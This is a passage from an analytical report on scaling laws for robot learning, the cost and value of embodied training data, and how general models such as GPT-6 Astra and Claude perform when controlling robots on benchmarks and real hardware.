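|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.25 | 71% | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 times |
| 1 | 25% | 2 times |

A power law is a straight line with a slope of −α on a graph with two logarithmic axes. A jump would appear as a bend, after which the error would fall much faster than the line predicts.

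Some researchers fit a log-linear law instead, in which every tenfold increase in data subtracts the same amount from the error. In *IronMind* (2026), the error fell by 0.058 for each tenfold increase between 250 and 10,000 hours. Over a range that short, a log-linear law and a weak power law are almost the same curve. They diverge with more data, and the log-linear law eventually predicts an error below zero.

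These studies usually measure error in predicting recorded movements. Researchers can measure this precisely by setting aside thousands of recordings for testing. Success on a real robot matters more but takes far longer to measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law, and faster than performance on language tasks. But it warns that most real-robot success rates come from tens or hundreds of trials, so the exponents are uncertain, and that nobody has established a reliable link between prediction error and success.

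### The largest collections

The studies with the most data come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Generalist AI offers its newer model to business partners (*GEN-1*, April 2026). NVIDIA, which published *EgoScale* (2026), sells chips and software to robot developers. Xiaomi (2026) makes consumer electronics and is developing robots for homes. The Kairos models come from ACE Robotics, which launched three commercial products alongside the previous version, according to a press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *ACE ROBOTICS Unveils Kairos 3.1 and Expands Its Embodied AI Stack*, 2026). The figures for the latest version are from an AI-written summary of the company's paper (Le Fil Robotique, *Kairos 3.2*, 2026).

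| Model | Pretraining data | Real-robot result |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours of manipulation | 64% average success on three tasks |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours, from devices worn by people | 99% on the same tasks |
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours of egocentric video | Success 54% higher than without pretraining |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers | 75% on four new tasks |
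| Kairos 3.2 | 200,000 hours of egocentric video | 75.0%, up from 46.4% with 50,000 hours |

NVIDIA's experiment produced the cleanest curve. The team trained models on five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and a log-linear law fitted the prediction error with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit. After further training on robot data, the models that had seen more video also completed more of five difficult tasks, such as rolling up a shirt, using a hand with 22 degrees of freedom. NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between prediction error and robot performance, so the link may hold within one well-controlled project, though nobody has shown that it holds generally.

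Xiaomi collected data with hand-held grippers, which record their own movement while a person uses them, and then added over 7,200 hours of robot data from real homes. It says success in unfamiliar settings kept rising with more data and larger models, with "no signs of saturation". With an average of fewer than 10 hours of demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 75% of the time at jobs like packing phones and refilling printers, compared with 40% for π<sub>0.5</sub>. With up to 40 hours, the figures were 85% and 53%. Every task score is a multiple of ten, which suggests there were few trials per task.

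Most of GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0 probably came from changes other than additional pretraining data. The models were tested on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. After only about an hour of robot data per task, a model with no pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. Pretraining data less than doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1, while failures fell from 36% to 1%. If data alone had caused that drop, the exponent would be about 5.8, ten times what the Kairos results imply. But GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and a new way of running the model. The gain from 19% to 64% is better evidence that pretraining helps, because both of those models had GEN-0's design.

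### What two points can show

Kairos 3.2 is useful as a worked example because Le Fil Robotique gives success rates for two amounts of data. The robots attempted tasks after seeing a few examples. Increasing the pretraining video from 50,000 to 200,000 hours cut failures from 53.6% to 25.0%. If failures follow a power law:

α = ln(53.6 / 25.0) / ln(200,000 / 50,000) = 0.763 / 1.386 ≈ 0.55

Another fourfold increase, to 800,000 hours, would lower the failure rate to 25.0 × 4<sup>−0.55</sup> ≈ 12%. Reaching 1% would take about 70 million hours.

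Two points can't establish that law, because many curves fit them. Suppose that 20% of attempts fail for reasons that more video can't fix, such as a weak gripper, and only the remaining failures follow a power law. That curve fits both results exactly and predicts 21% failures at 800,000 hours. A straight line plotted against the logarithm of the hours also fits both results, but it predicts an impossible 104% success rate at 800,000 hours.

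Chance adds to the uncertainty. The two success rates match 13 and 21 successes in 28 trials each. If those were the real counts, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent would run from about 0.03 to 1.08, and the forecast failure rate at 800,000 hours could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Ten times as many trials would narrow the exponent's interval to 0.38–0.72. The larger model may also have trained for longer, in which case some of the gain came from extra computing power.

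Forecasts of this kind have already gone wrong on a smaller scale. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a robot folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% after 120 hours. The hours also increased fourfold here, and failures fell from 66% to 16%, which implies an exponent of about 1. Extending that trend predicts 12% failures at 160 hours, but the robot failed 18% of the time, slightly more than at 120 hours.

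### Longer curves

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) covers a hundredfold range. Its robots attempted unfamiliar tasks zero-shot, after training on four amounts of data. The last column applies the Kairos calculation to each step:

| Hours | Success | Failures | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 82.9% | |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 77.4% | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0.04 |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 55.9% | 0.15 |

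The exponent roughly triples in the last step, which is the closest any of these curves comes to a sharp turn. The models received different amounts of computing power, so the data may not be the cause. Even at the new exponent of 0.15, halving the failures again would take about a hundred times more data, or roughly 3 million hours. One skill, closing a zip, failed in all 240 trials, which covered all four amounts of data and two types of robot.

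More of the same data can also stop helping. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested simulated robots in randomly varied scenes. Success rose from 59.9% with 2,005 hours of robot data to 71.0% with 8,475 hours, but was 70.8% with 14,618 hours, apparently because the operators kept recording in similar surroundings. Adding 45,938 hours of first-person video raised success to 74.4%. In *Any2Act* (2026), where a robot watches a demonstration of a task before attempting it, success rose from 42.6% with 2,000 hours to 65.1% with 10,000, which implies an exponent of 0.31 for the fall in failure rate.

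The exponents in these studies therefore range from 0.04 to about 1. They come from different robots and tasks, and some tasks respond much less to extra data than others. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) investigates one reason. On three tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The number needed for a given success rate, *N*, also rose steeply as the task allowed less room for error:

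log *N* = *a* + *b* / (*P* − *c*)

*P* is the tolerance, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. Suppose *c* is zero and the last term multiplies the data requirement by 10 at a tolerance of 4 millimetres. The multiplier would then be 100 at 2 millimetres and 10,000 at 1 millimetre. A robot could therefore learn to tidy toys well with far less data than it would need to repair a watch.

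### Do the reported thresholds hide smooth curves?

Generalist AI reports that its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training went on, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition" in model size and compares it to ossification, a known problem in which a small model trained on a lot of data becomes harder to train further.

It does not follow that anything special happens near 7 billion parameters. The graph has no models between 1 and 6 billion, and it shows prediction error on a single withheld task. A standard kind of scaling law for language models, with no threshold in it, would produce a similar picture:

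error = size term + data term

The size term shrinks with a larger model, and the data term with more data. Suppose the size term is 0.30 for a small model and 0.10 for a large one, and the data term has fallen to 0.04 for both. Halving the data term cuts the small model's error by 6%, from 0.34 to 0.32, and the large model's by 14%, from 0.14 to 0.12. The small model's curve looks flat first because its size term dominates sooner. Testing models of intermediate sizes could show whether the curves change gradually with model size.

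The threshold that Kareer and colleagues found concerns the variety of data. They started with versions of π<sub>0.5</sub> that had trained on none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the available combinations of scene and task for the target robots, or on all of those plus recordings from other robots. They then taught each version new situations using robot data alone or robot data plus human video. The video did nothing for the versions with none or a quarter of the variety, and helped a good deal from three-quarters upwards. With the full mixture, it produced these gains:

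| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

These are large gains from a total of 14 hours of human video. The egg task is the most striking because no robot recording showed sorting, and the robot did not learn to sort from more varied robot data alone.

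A smooth fall in error can still look like a threshold when the score counts only complete successes. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong, so that success = (1 − ε)<sup>20</sup>, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. Let ε fall as a power law with an exponent of 0.5:

| Hours of data | Errors per step | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 12% |
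| 16,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 64,000 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 256,000 | 1.25% | 78% |

Errors halve at every row, yet the robot would appear to go from hopeless to fairly competent between 1,000 and 64,000 hours. Kareer and colleagues scored the two tidying tasks as success or failure, so the threshold they found could partly reflect steady improvement that this scoring hid. The overlap between the model's representations of people and robots grew without a visible break, which fits that explanation. However, their scores for the egg and table tasks count individual objects, and those also showed little or no benefit at low variety. The study tested too few levels of variety to show whether the threshold comes from the scoring.

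Even if the error rate falls smoothly, the practical effects can be abrupt. A robot that succeeds 64% of the time completes fewer than two tasks for every failure, so someone has to stand beside it. At 99%, it completes 99 tasks for every failure, and one person might look after a room full of robots. A company could go from buying no robots to buying thousands over a fairly small part of the curve. Warehouse workers and their employers would experience this as a sudden change, but it would not raise an index of mathematics, coding and science.

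### An hour is not a standard unit

Hours of data predict skill poorly across different models. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) lists results on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered scenes. π<sub>0</sub>, which trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, scored 53.6%. A model less than half its size that trained on 6,383 hours scored 84.5%, about the same as the newer π<sub>0.5</sub>.

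Generalist AI compared eight pretraining datasets from its suppliers and concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than quantity. Combining two kinds of data from one supplier gave a higher prediction error than using either kind alone, though the combination did better on a measure of how realistic the model's range of movements was.

The broadest controlled comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues. They trained 89 versions of a robot model and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Every version learned from recordings of the target robot, and most also learned from other data, which is called co-training. General image-and-text data and recordings from other robots both helped with unseen tasks, changed surroundings and unfamiliar instructions,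 but neither made a significant difference on familiar tasks. Recordings from other robots worked best early in training, before the model specialised in the target robot.

Physical Intelligence ran a similar test on π<sub>0.5</sub> by leaving out one source of data at a time. On familiar kinds of object, the full model followed instructions 86% of the time. The rate fell to 74% without data from other types of robot, and to 66% without recordings of fixed robot arms in many other homes. Removing web data made no difference, but according to the survey of vision-language-action models, web data did help with objects missing from the robot recordings.

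In all these experiments, general data improves robots, whereas spillover would mean robot data improving general abilities. Lin and colleagues found that when the underlying model was trained only on robot data, it lost some of its image and language abilities, a familiar problem known as forgetting. Co-training prevented the loss.

### Learning from ordinary video

Egocentric recordings with tracked hands are much rarer than ordinary video, so developers also try to use video that wasn't filmed to train robots. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), built on the joint-embedding approach that LeCun favours, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It then needed fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how an arm's movements change a scene. To carry out a task, it predicted the results of several possible movements and chose the one whose result was closest to a picture of the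 goal. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing new objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

Other companies turn video generators into world action models, which predict both the next frames and the movements that would produce them. Runway's *Praxis-1*, whose weights anyone can download, learned mostly from third-person video instead of teleoperation, according to Le Fil Robotique, and can lift cans or pack gift bags. Another, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained mainly on video. The company says the model set a record on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. The training set of Cosmos 3, a family of world models, also contains far more video than action data, with 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples, according to NVIDIA's *Beyond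 VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation*.

Training on ordinary video may not be enough to teach a robot skilled hand movements. *Motus2* (2026) compared three versions of a model, all given the same final training on the target robot and tested 20 times on each of five tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb. The version that started from a general video generator never succeeded. Pretraining on first-person recordings raised the average success rate to 51%, and further training on robot data raised it to 84%. General video shows less of what hands do than first-person recordings, and it contains no record of hand movements, so this experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

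*SWAM* (2026) also found that robots failed every real task without video pretraining. It tested models at points from 22,500 to 90,000 hours of pretraining video, but these were successive stages of a single training run. The later models had more training as well as more video, so the curve can't separate the effect of data from the effect of computing power.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robotics faces a "100,000-year data gap". That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model, and robots have nothing comparable. The estimate agrees with LeCun's 400,000 years, which assumes eight hours of reading a day. In hours, the gap is:

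100,000 years × 8,766 hours ≈ 877 million hours

By this standard, GEN-1's half a million hours are 57 years' worth of data. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a fleet that recorded more than 80,000 hours of mobile robots handling objects, or nine years' worth.

Generalist AI responded to this kind of worry under the heading "Robotics Is No Longer Limited By Data", saying it was already recording over 10,000 hours a week and speeding up. At 10,000 hours a week, closing the gap would take almost 1,700 years. A better reply is that an hour of reading and an hour of folding shirts aren't equivalent. At Epoch AI's rate for converting video to tokens, 230 million hours would match the language model's text, though that rate probably overstates how much useful information video contains. Robots also may not need to match language models, since a robot that loads dishwashers doesn't need to know contract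 law. GEN-1's use of one hour of data per task is also good evidence for Jang's view that a robot needs little data of its own.

Teleoperation is the most expensive way to record robot data. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators each worked four eight-hour days to produce 600 demonstrations totalling 24 hours, so each recorded hour took 2.7 hours of labour. At $20 an hour, that labour costs $53, not including the robot. Collection took much less labour once the robots could attempt the task themselves. One person supervising four robots collected another 600 attempts in six or seven hours.

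People can also record data without a robot, using hand-held grippers or head cameras. If someone recorded for three-quarters of a paid shift, an hour of data would cost about $27 at the same wage. It could cost much less if people wore the camera while doing their existing jobs. According to Generalist AI, the movements are also more natural than in teleoperation, where people work slowly, with a delay and no sense of touch. MolmoBot's developers estimated that simulated data costs even less, at $2 to $5 an hour, but it can only cover tasks that a simulator can reproduce.

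These figures give a rough idea of how long different methods would take to record 877 million hours:

| Method | Hours recorded a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full-time teleoperators, at Zetta-RSR's rate | 750,000 | 1,170 |
| 10,000 robots working unaided, 20 hours a day | 73 million | 12 |
| A million people wearing cameras, 4 hours a day for 220 days | 880 million | 1 |

The robots' hours would be less useful for training than the table implies, since a working robot mostly repeats what it can already do. Goldberg nevertheless sees working robots as the way to get enough data. Conventional engineering can make them useful enough to sell, and they can then collect data while they work, as self-driving cars do.

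The last row is the most plausible route to a sudden gain in robot skill. A million cameras is a large but ordinary order for the electronics industry, and within a year they would increase Kairos 3.2's data more than 4,000-fold. The effect depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well. If the exponent is 0.55, a thousandfold increase in data would cut Kairos's failures from 25% to less than 1%. If it is 0.15, the steepest value in the GE-Act experiment, the same increase would cut that model's failures from 56% to 20%, so its robots would still drop something every few minutes.

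## Language models put in charge of robots

General capability might make a model good at controlling robots, rather than robot training making a model more capable in general. In July 2026, the best general-purpose models could rarely complete a simple task with a robot arm. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which later outscored every specialised model on a public robot benchmark. It is unclear how much of that skill came from general ability, because OpenAI may have trained Astra partly on robot data.

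### Anthropic's tests

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave general-purpose models from Anthropic and other companies control of several simulated robots and a real Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from Anthropic's earlier Project Fetch. The models had up to four ways to control a robot:

- Direct control: the model chooses each low-level command, such as the force a motor applies.
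- Programming: the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands.
- Training: the model designs a reward, trains a new policy by reinforcement learning and then uses it.
- Supervision: the model gives instructions to a pretrained policy, which works out the detailed movements.

Language models mostly failed when they controlled robots directly. In one test, they had to use a simulated arm to complete kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. They told the gripper how to move and saw new images after each movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing, often reaching the right object and sometimes grasping it.

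Walking robots pose an additional problem because they fall over if nothing corrects their balance in time. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control requires about 83 commands a second. The models could give only 0.2 to 0.4, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times faster. The researchers removed this handicap by pausing the simulation while each model generated its response, but still no model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

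The models did much better with a pretrained policy. They could steer a four-legged robot through simple courses by sending directions to a walking policy. On the kitchen tasks, they could accept, change or replace each movement proposed by MolmoAct, an earlier version of MolmoAct2. They succeeded far more often this way than with direct control, but every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because they overrode good movements. Supervising MolmoAct was more useful on three new tasks that it could not do by itself, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts at them.

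The models' main weakness seems to have been judging where things were. The researchers let the models place a cursor on the gripper camera's image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Extra reasoning time made little difference to most models. On the real Go2, no model could complete a loop of the office corridors. One saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot.

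Physical skill nevertheless improved from one generation of models to the next. On a combined scale covering most of the tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview 0.389. The improvement was steadiest when a pretrained policy handled the movements.

### How Astra controls an arm

Language models have helped control robots since at least 2022, when Google introduced SayCan. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that SayCan's language model could work out that cleaning up a spill required a rag, but needed other software to pick up the rag. Astra can choose the robot's movements itself.

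Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, connected Astra to a simulated robot with two arms. Each attempt at a task is a repeated loop:

1. Astra receives an instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the current position of each gripper.
2. It replies with a target for one or both grippers. The target can include a position in metres, an angle in degrees, and how far the gripper should open.
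3. Conventional software checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and moves the arm there.
4. Astra receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target.
5. It chooses the next movement, and can make up to 100 such decisions before the attempt ends.

The software in the third step calculates geometry and has no learned skills. Astra gets no depth measurements or object coordinates, and it has no ready-made command for picking something up. It has to estimate from flat images where a pair of scissors is and how far to lower the gripper.

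The fourth step lets Astra correct its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight pick-up problems that Astra had already solved. It solved all eight with the camera images upside down, and four with the signs of its position coordinates reversed. In one of the four, it identified the edge of the table in a wrist camera image, inferred that it had confused forwards with backwards, and changed direction. When the researchers shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres in a random direction, Astra still solved three of the eight.

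### The first RoboDojo results

RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task and compared it with 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, and the best specialised model, DM0.5, succeeded 19.3% of the time. The overall figures are averages of five categories:

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
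|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra leads only because of the open-ended tasks, such as sorting objects according to a spoken-style instruction. Without that category, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. RoboDojo provides no demonstrations of the open-ended tasks for specialised models to learn from, so general knowledge should help most on these tasks. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the specialised models, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

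On tasks that demand precision, Astra often seemed to choose the right action but couldn't carry it out. In a task based on mah-jong, it chose the correct tile but failed all 50 attempts, while the best specialised model succeeded 90% of the time. Astra never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

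Zhang and colleagues tested two other general-purpose models with the same controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded 1.9% of the time, though it had only ten attempts per task. The conversion software therefore can't explain Astra's success. Astra also scored 29.0 on a scale that gives partial credit, compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.5, so the gap isn't just an effect of counting only complete successes. GPT-5.5 can write programs and answer science questions, so those abilities evidently don't guarantee skill with a robot arm.

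Astra's success rate depends heavily on the test and on how researchers connect the model to the robot. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports success rates of 26.9% on RoboDojo, 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0 (another test with two arms), and 19.0% on a benchmark that uses many-jointed hands. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares direct control with an agent setup that gives the same model better tools and instructions. These changes raised success at sorting objects by verbal instruction from 30% to 92%, and success at picking the right object from a conveyor belt from 4% to 34%.

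### Demonstrations and extra time

Astra's most impressive result is an 81.9% success rate on RoboDojo, reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks. However, the test conditions were much easier than in the first evaluation.

Astra first studied the demonstrations used to train specialised models. It wrote notes on each task, saved useful images and movements, and wrote small programs to adapt those movements to new scenes. It could consult all of this during the test. This was in-context learning, because its parameters didn't change. The researchers also let it take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

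The extra steps made the larger difference. With demonstrations but the standard step limit, Astra's success rate was 29.7% in the study's comparison of different setups. Extending the limit roughly tripled that rate, because Astra completed about three-quarters of the attempts it had left unfinished. The 29.7% is the fairer comparison with DM0.5's 19.3%, since the specialised models also had to finish within the standard limit. The 81.9% shows how often Astra can recover from its mistakes when it has plenty of time.

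These simulations pause while Astra computes. The standard RoboDojo limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. With the extended limit, the average attempt took more than three hours. Even on LIBERO-Long++, where Astra succeeded more than 97% of the time at the standard limit, each attempt took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens. The researchers estimate the cost at roughly a dollar per million tokens. That is reasonable for a research experiment, but too slow and expensive for a simple chore like putting away a cup.

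Demonstrations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single example with images and gripper positions, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% on the same set of problems. A written description of the example lowered it to 12.9%. But in the 12-benchmark study, demonstrations raised success on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. One likely reason is that Astra could use many examples there to write programs, whereas a single example may have led it to copy positions that were wrong for the new scene.

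The benefit was also smaller on tasks that differed from the demonstrations. Of RoboDojo's five task categories, Astra did worst on the open-ended one, where it had to rely on notes from the other four. Its best results therefore still depend on embodied data, though it reads the data before a test instead of training on it.

### Failures on real robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes tests on eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of robotic hands and a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations, but people wrote instructions about each robot and, in some cases, the task. Most attempts had a time limit of an hour. The results varied greatly with the type of task:

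| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

Remarkably, one model could operate all eight robots without further training. But failures matter more in the real world than in simulation. A gripper that pressed too hard on the table could trigger a safety stop, and overheating motors ended both attempts to collect flowers with a wheeled robot. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for Astra to respond, and one attempt to handle an object took more than an hour. With the robotic hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy, then succeeded three times out of three after people supplied ready-made grasping movements.

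Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They give no overall success rate, so their tests don't establish how common the danger is.

A robot in a home would also have to cope with things that change while it is deciding what to do. The 12-benchmark study tested this in a simulated flat where time kept running while Astra thought. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the egg charred before the burner was off. It also left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. In another mistake, it kept pushing a tap that needed turning, and the sink overflowed. These were a few selected runs, but a test that pauses the world and checks only the final result wouldn't reveal any of these mistakes.

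### What was Astra trained on?

Vedder says Astra was the first publicly released vision and language model pretrained on both egocentric and teleoperation data, and that this is why it can control robots. Others describe it as a general model that can control robots without robot training. These accounts lead to opposite conclusions about the value of embodied data.

Some of the disagreement is about what "zero-shot" means. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that nobody fine-tuned Astra for their evaluation. OpenAI could still have included millions of robot recordings in its original training. Vedder's evidence for the claim about Astra's training data is also unclear. The tests cited, by the evaluator Robocurve, are more direct evidence that Astra can control robots than evidence of what it was trained on.

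OpenAI had the staff and the motive to collect such data. According to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on a Business Insider investigation, OpenAI began building a robot data laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. By January 2026, about 100 people were collecting data there in three shifts. This makes Vedder's claim plausible, but a company can collect data for a separate robot model without using it to train its main one.

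OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. So OpenAI did not make Astra the way Google made its robot model RT-2, by training a finished language model further on robot recordings. Astra could still have learned from robot recordings alongside text and images from the start.

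In the 12-benchmark study, Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it specified gripper positions and 9.7% when it specified joint angles. Robot logs often contain joint angles, so a model that had learned mainly from such logs might have done better with them. The result is a clue that Astra didn't learn mainly from logs, but not a decisive one, because logs can also record gripper positions, which are easier to relate to an image.

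In the same study, Astra had to use a two-armed robot to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the mouth of the vase. Astra moved the other arm until its camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. People who teleoperate robots rarely do this, because they can usually see the scene directly. Astra is therefore unlikely to have learned this by imitating them, although it may have learned other movements that way.

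Training on computer use could also have helped. At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* emphasised the model's ability to use software and showed it designing a circuit board and a car transmission. To use a design program, a model has to find positions in an image, act on them and check the result, much as Astra does when it controls a robot. Williams says this improvement in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether Astra could control robots.

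If Astra had no robot recordings in its training data, its results are strong evidence that general ability can produce physical skill. A model could learn enough from text, images and software to beat specialised robot models on tasks that depend on understanding. Robot companies would then need their own data mainly for speed and precision.

If Vedder is right, the results instead support the familiar claim that embodied data makes better robots. Astra would be a much larger example of mixing robot data with general data, as Google did with PaLM-E. The robot data might also have improved Astra's other abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but we can't tell whether the robot data contributed without comparing Astra to a matched model trained without it.

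Vedder's account is plausible but unproven. Astra is good evidence that one model can have both general ability and some physical skill, but until OpenAI settles the question, we can't infer much from it about which caused the other.

### OpenAI disbands its robotics team

OpenAI has closed its separate robotics group, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, Fortune, November 13, 2026). The researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied robotics staff moved to a division under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI confirmed the change and said it would speed up work on robots. The company still plans to build a humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to demonstrate in 2027.

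OpenAI told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build robot models from their work on video generators such as Sora, which seemed a natural starting point because they have to learn something about how objects move. General models, including Astra, then turned out to be able to control robots directly, and OpenAI decided that its robotics researchers should work on those instead. This account makes Astra's robot skill sound unexpected, which fits the view that it came from general training. But OpenAI could also have been surprised if it had added robot data to the training mixture and the data had worked better than expected.

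Money may have influenced the decision too. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", and OpenAI had already dropped Sora. Shao reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, while it was seeking investment and preparing for a possible stock market listing. Merging two research groups is a sensible way to save money even if specialised robot models are promising.

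It was the second time OpenAI had closed a robotics team. The first, which trained the robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, closed in 2020. According to The Decoder, OpenAI believed that it could reach general AI faster without robots and that robot data was too scarce. Later events have partly supported that decision, since OpenAI concentrated on language models and eventually produced one that could control robots. Advocates of embodiment had expected general intelligence to need a body first. But OpenAI had been rebuilding its robotics work for well over a year before it released Astra, so this is not clear evidence that robot skill can emerge without robotics research.

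### Whether specialised robot models will survive

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is another use for a general model, like writing software or reviewing contracts. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement.

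A study by NVIDIA supports this view. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that an agent using Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on RoboLab-120, a simulated test of handling objects, compared with 51% for the best specialised models. That result relied on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Astra generated the movements directly, it scored 66.3%, still well ahead of the specialised models.

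Sceptics point to speed and reliability. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and won't "just take over everything". It is also too large to run on a robot, so a robot that depended on it would need a smaller onboard model in case the internet connection failed. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, similarly objects that a delay or lost connection could be unacceptable in a factory. O'Shei also cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who says that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

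Other companies are still investing heavily in robot models. 宋 notes that Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in the months before OpenAI's reorganisation, and that Figure arranged to use up to 100,000 GPUs to train its models. This investment shows that the industry has not accepted OpenAI's conclusion, though these companies would be slow to admit that a general model had made their products unnecessary.

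The two kinds of model currently work best together. The 12-benchmark study paired Astra with a version of π<sub>0.5</sub> trained on RoboDojo, all within the standard step limit:

| Setup | Success on RoboDojo | Tokens used by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets goals, π<sub>0.5</sub> moves unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
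| Astra checks π<sub>0.5</sub>'s movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Astra studies demonstrations and checks π<sub>0.5</sub>'s movements | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

Astra improved π<sub>0.5</sub>'s results by checking its movements, whereas the general models in Anthropic's tests made MolmoAct's results worse. Astra may be a better supervisor, but it also had more room to improve results, because π<sub>0.5</sub> was weak on RoboDojo while MolmoAct was already good at most of its tasks. Setting goals without checking the movements did not help at all, so better planning alone does not explain Astra's improvement.

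*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 85.6% of the combined system's control steps followed π<sub>0.5</sub> and Astra generated or corrected the rest. This division of labour suits a slow model that can interpret the task and a fast one trained on the movements.

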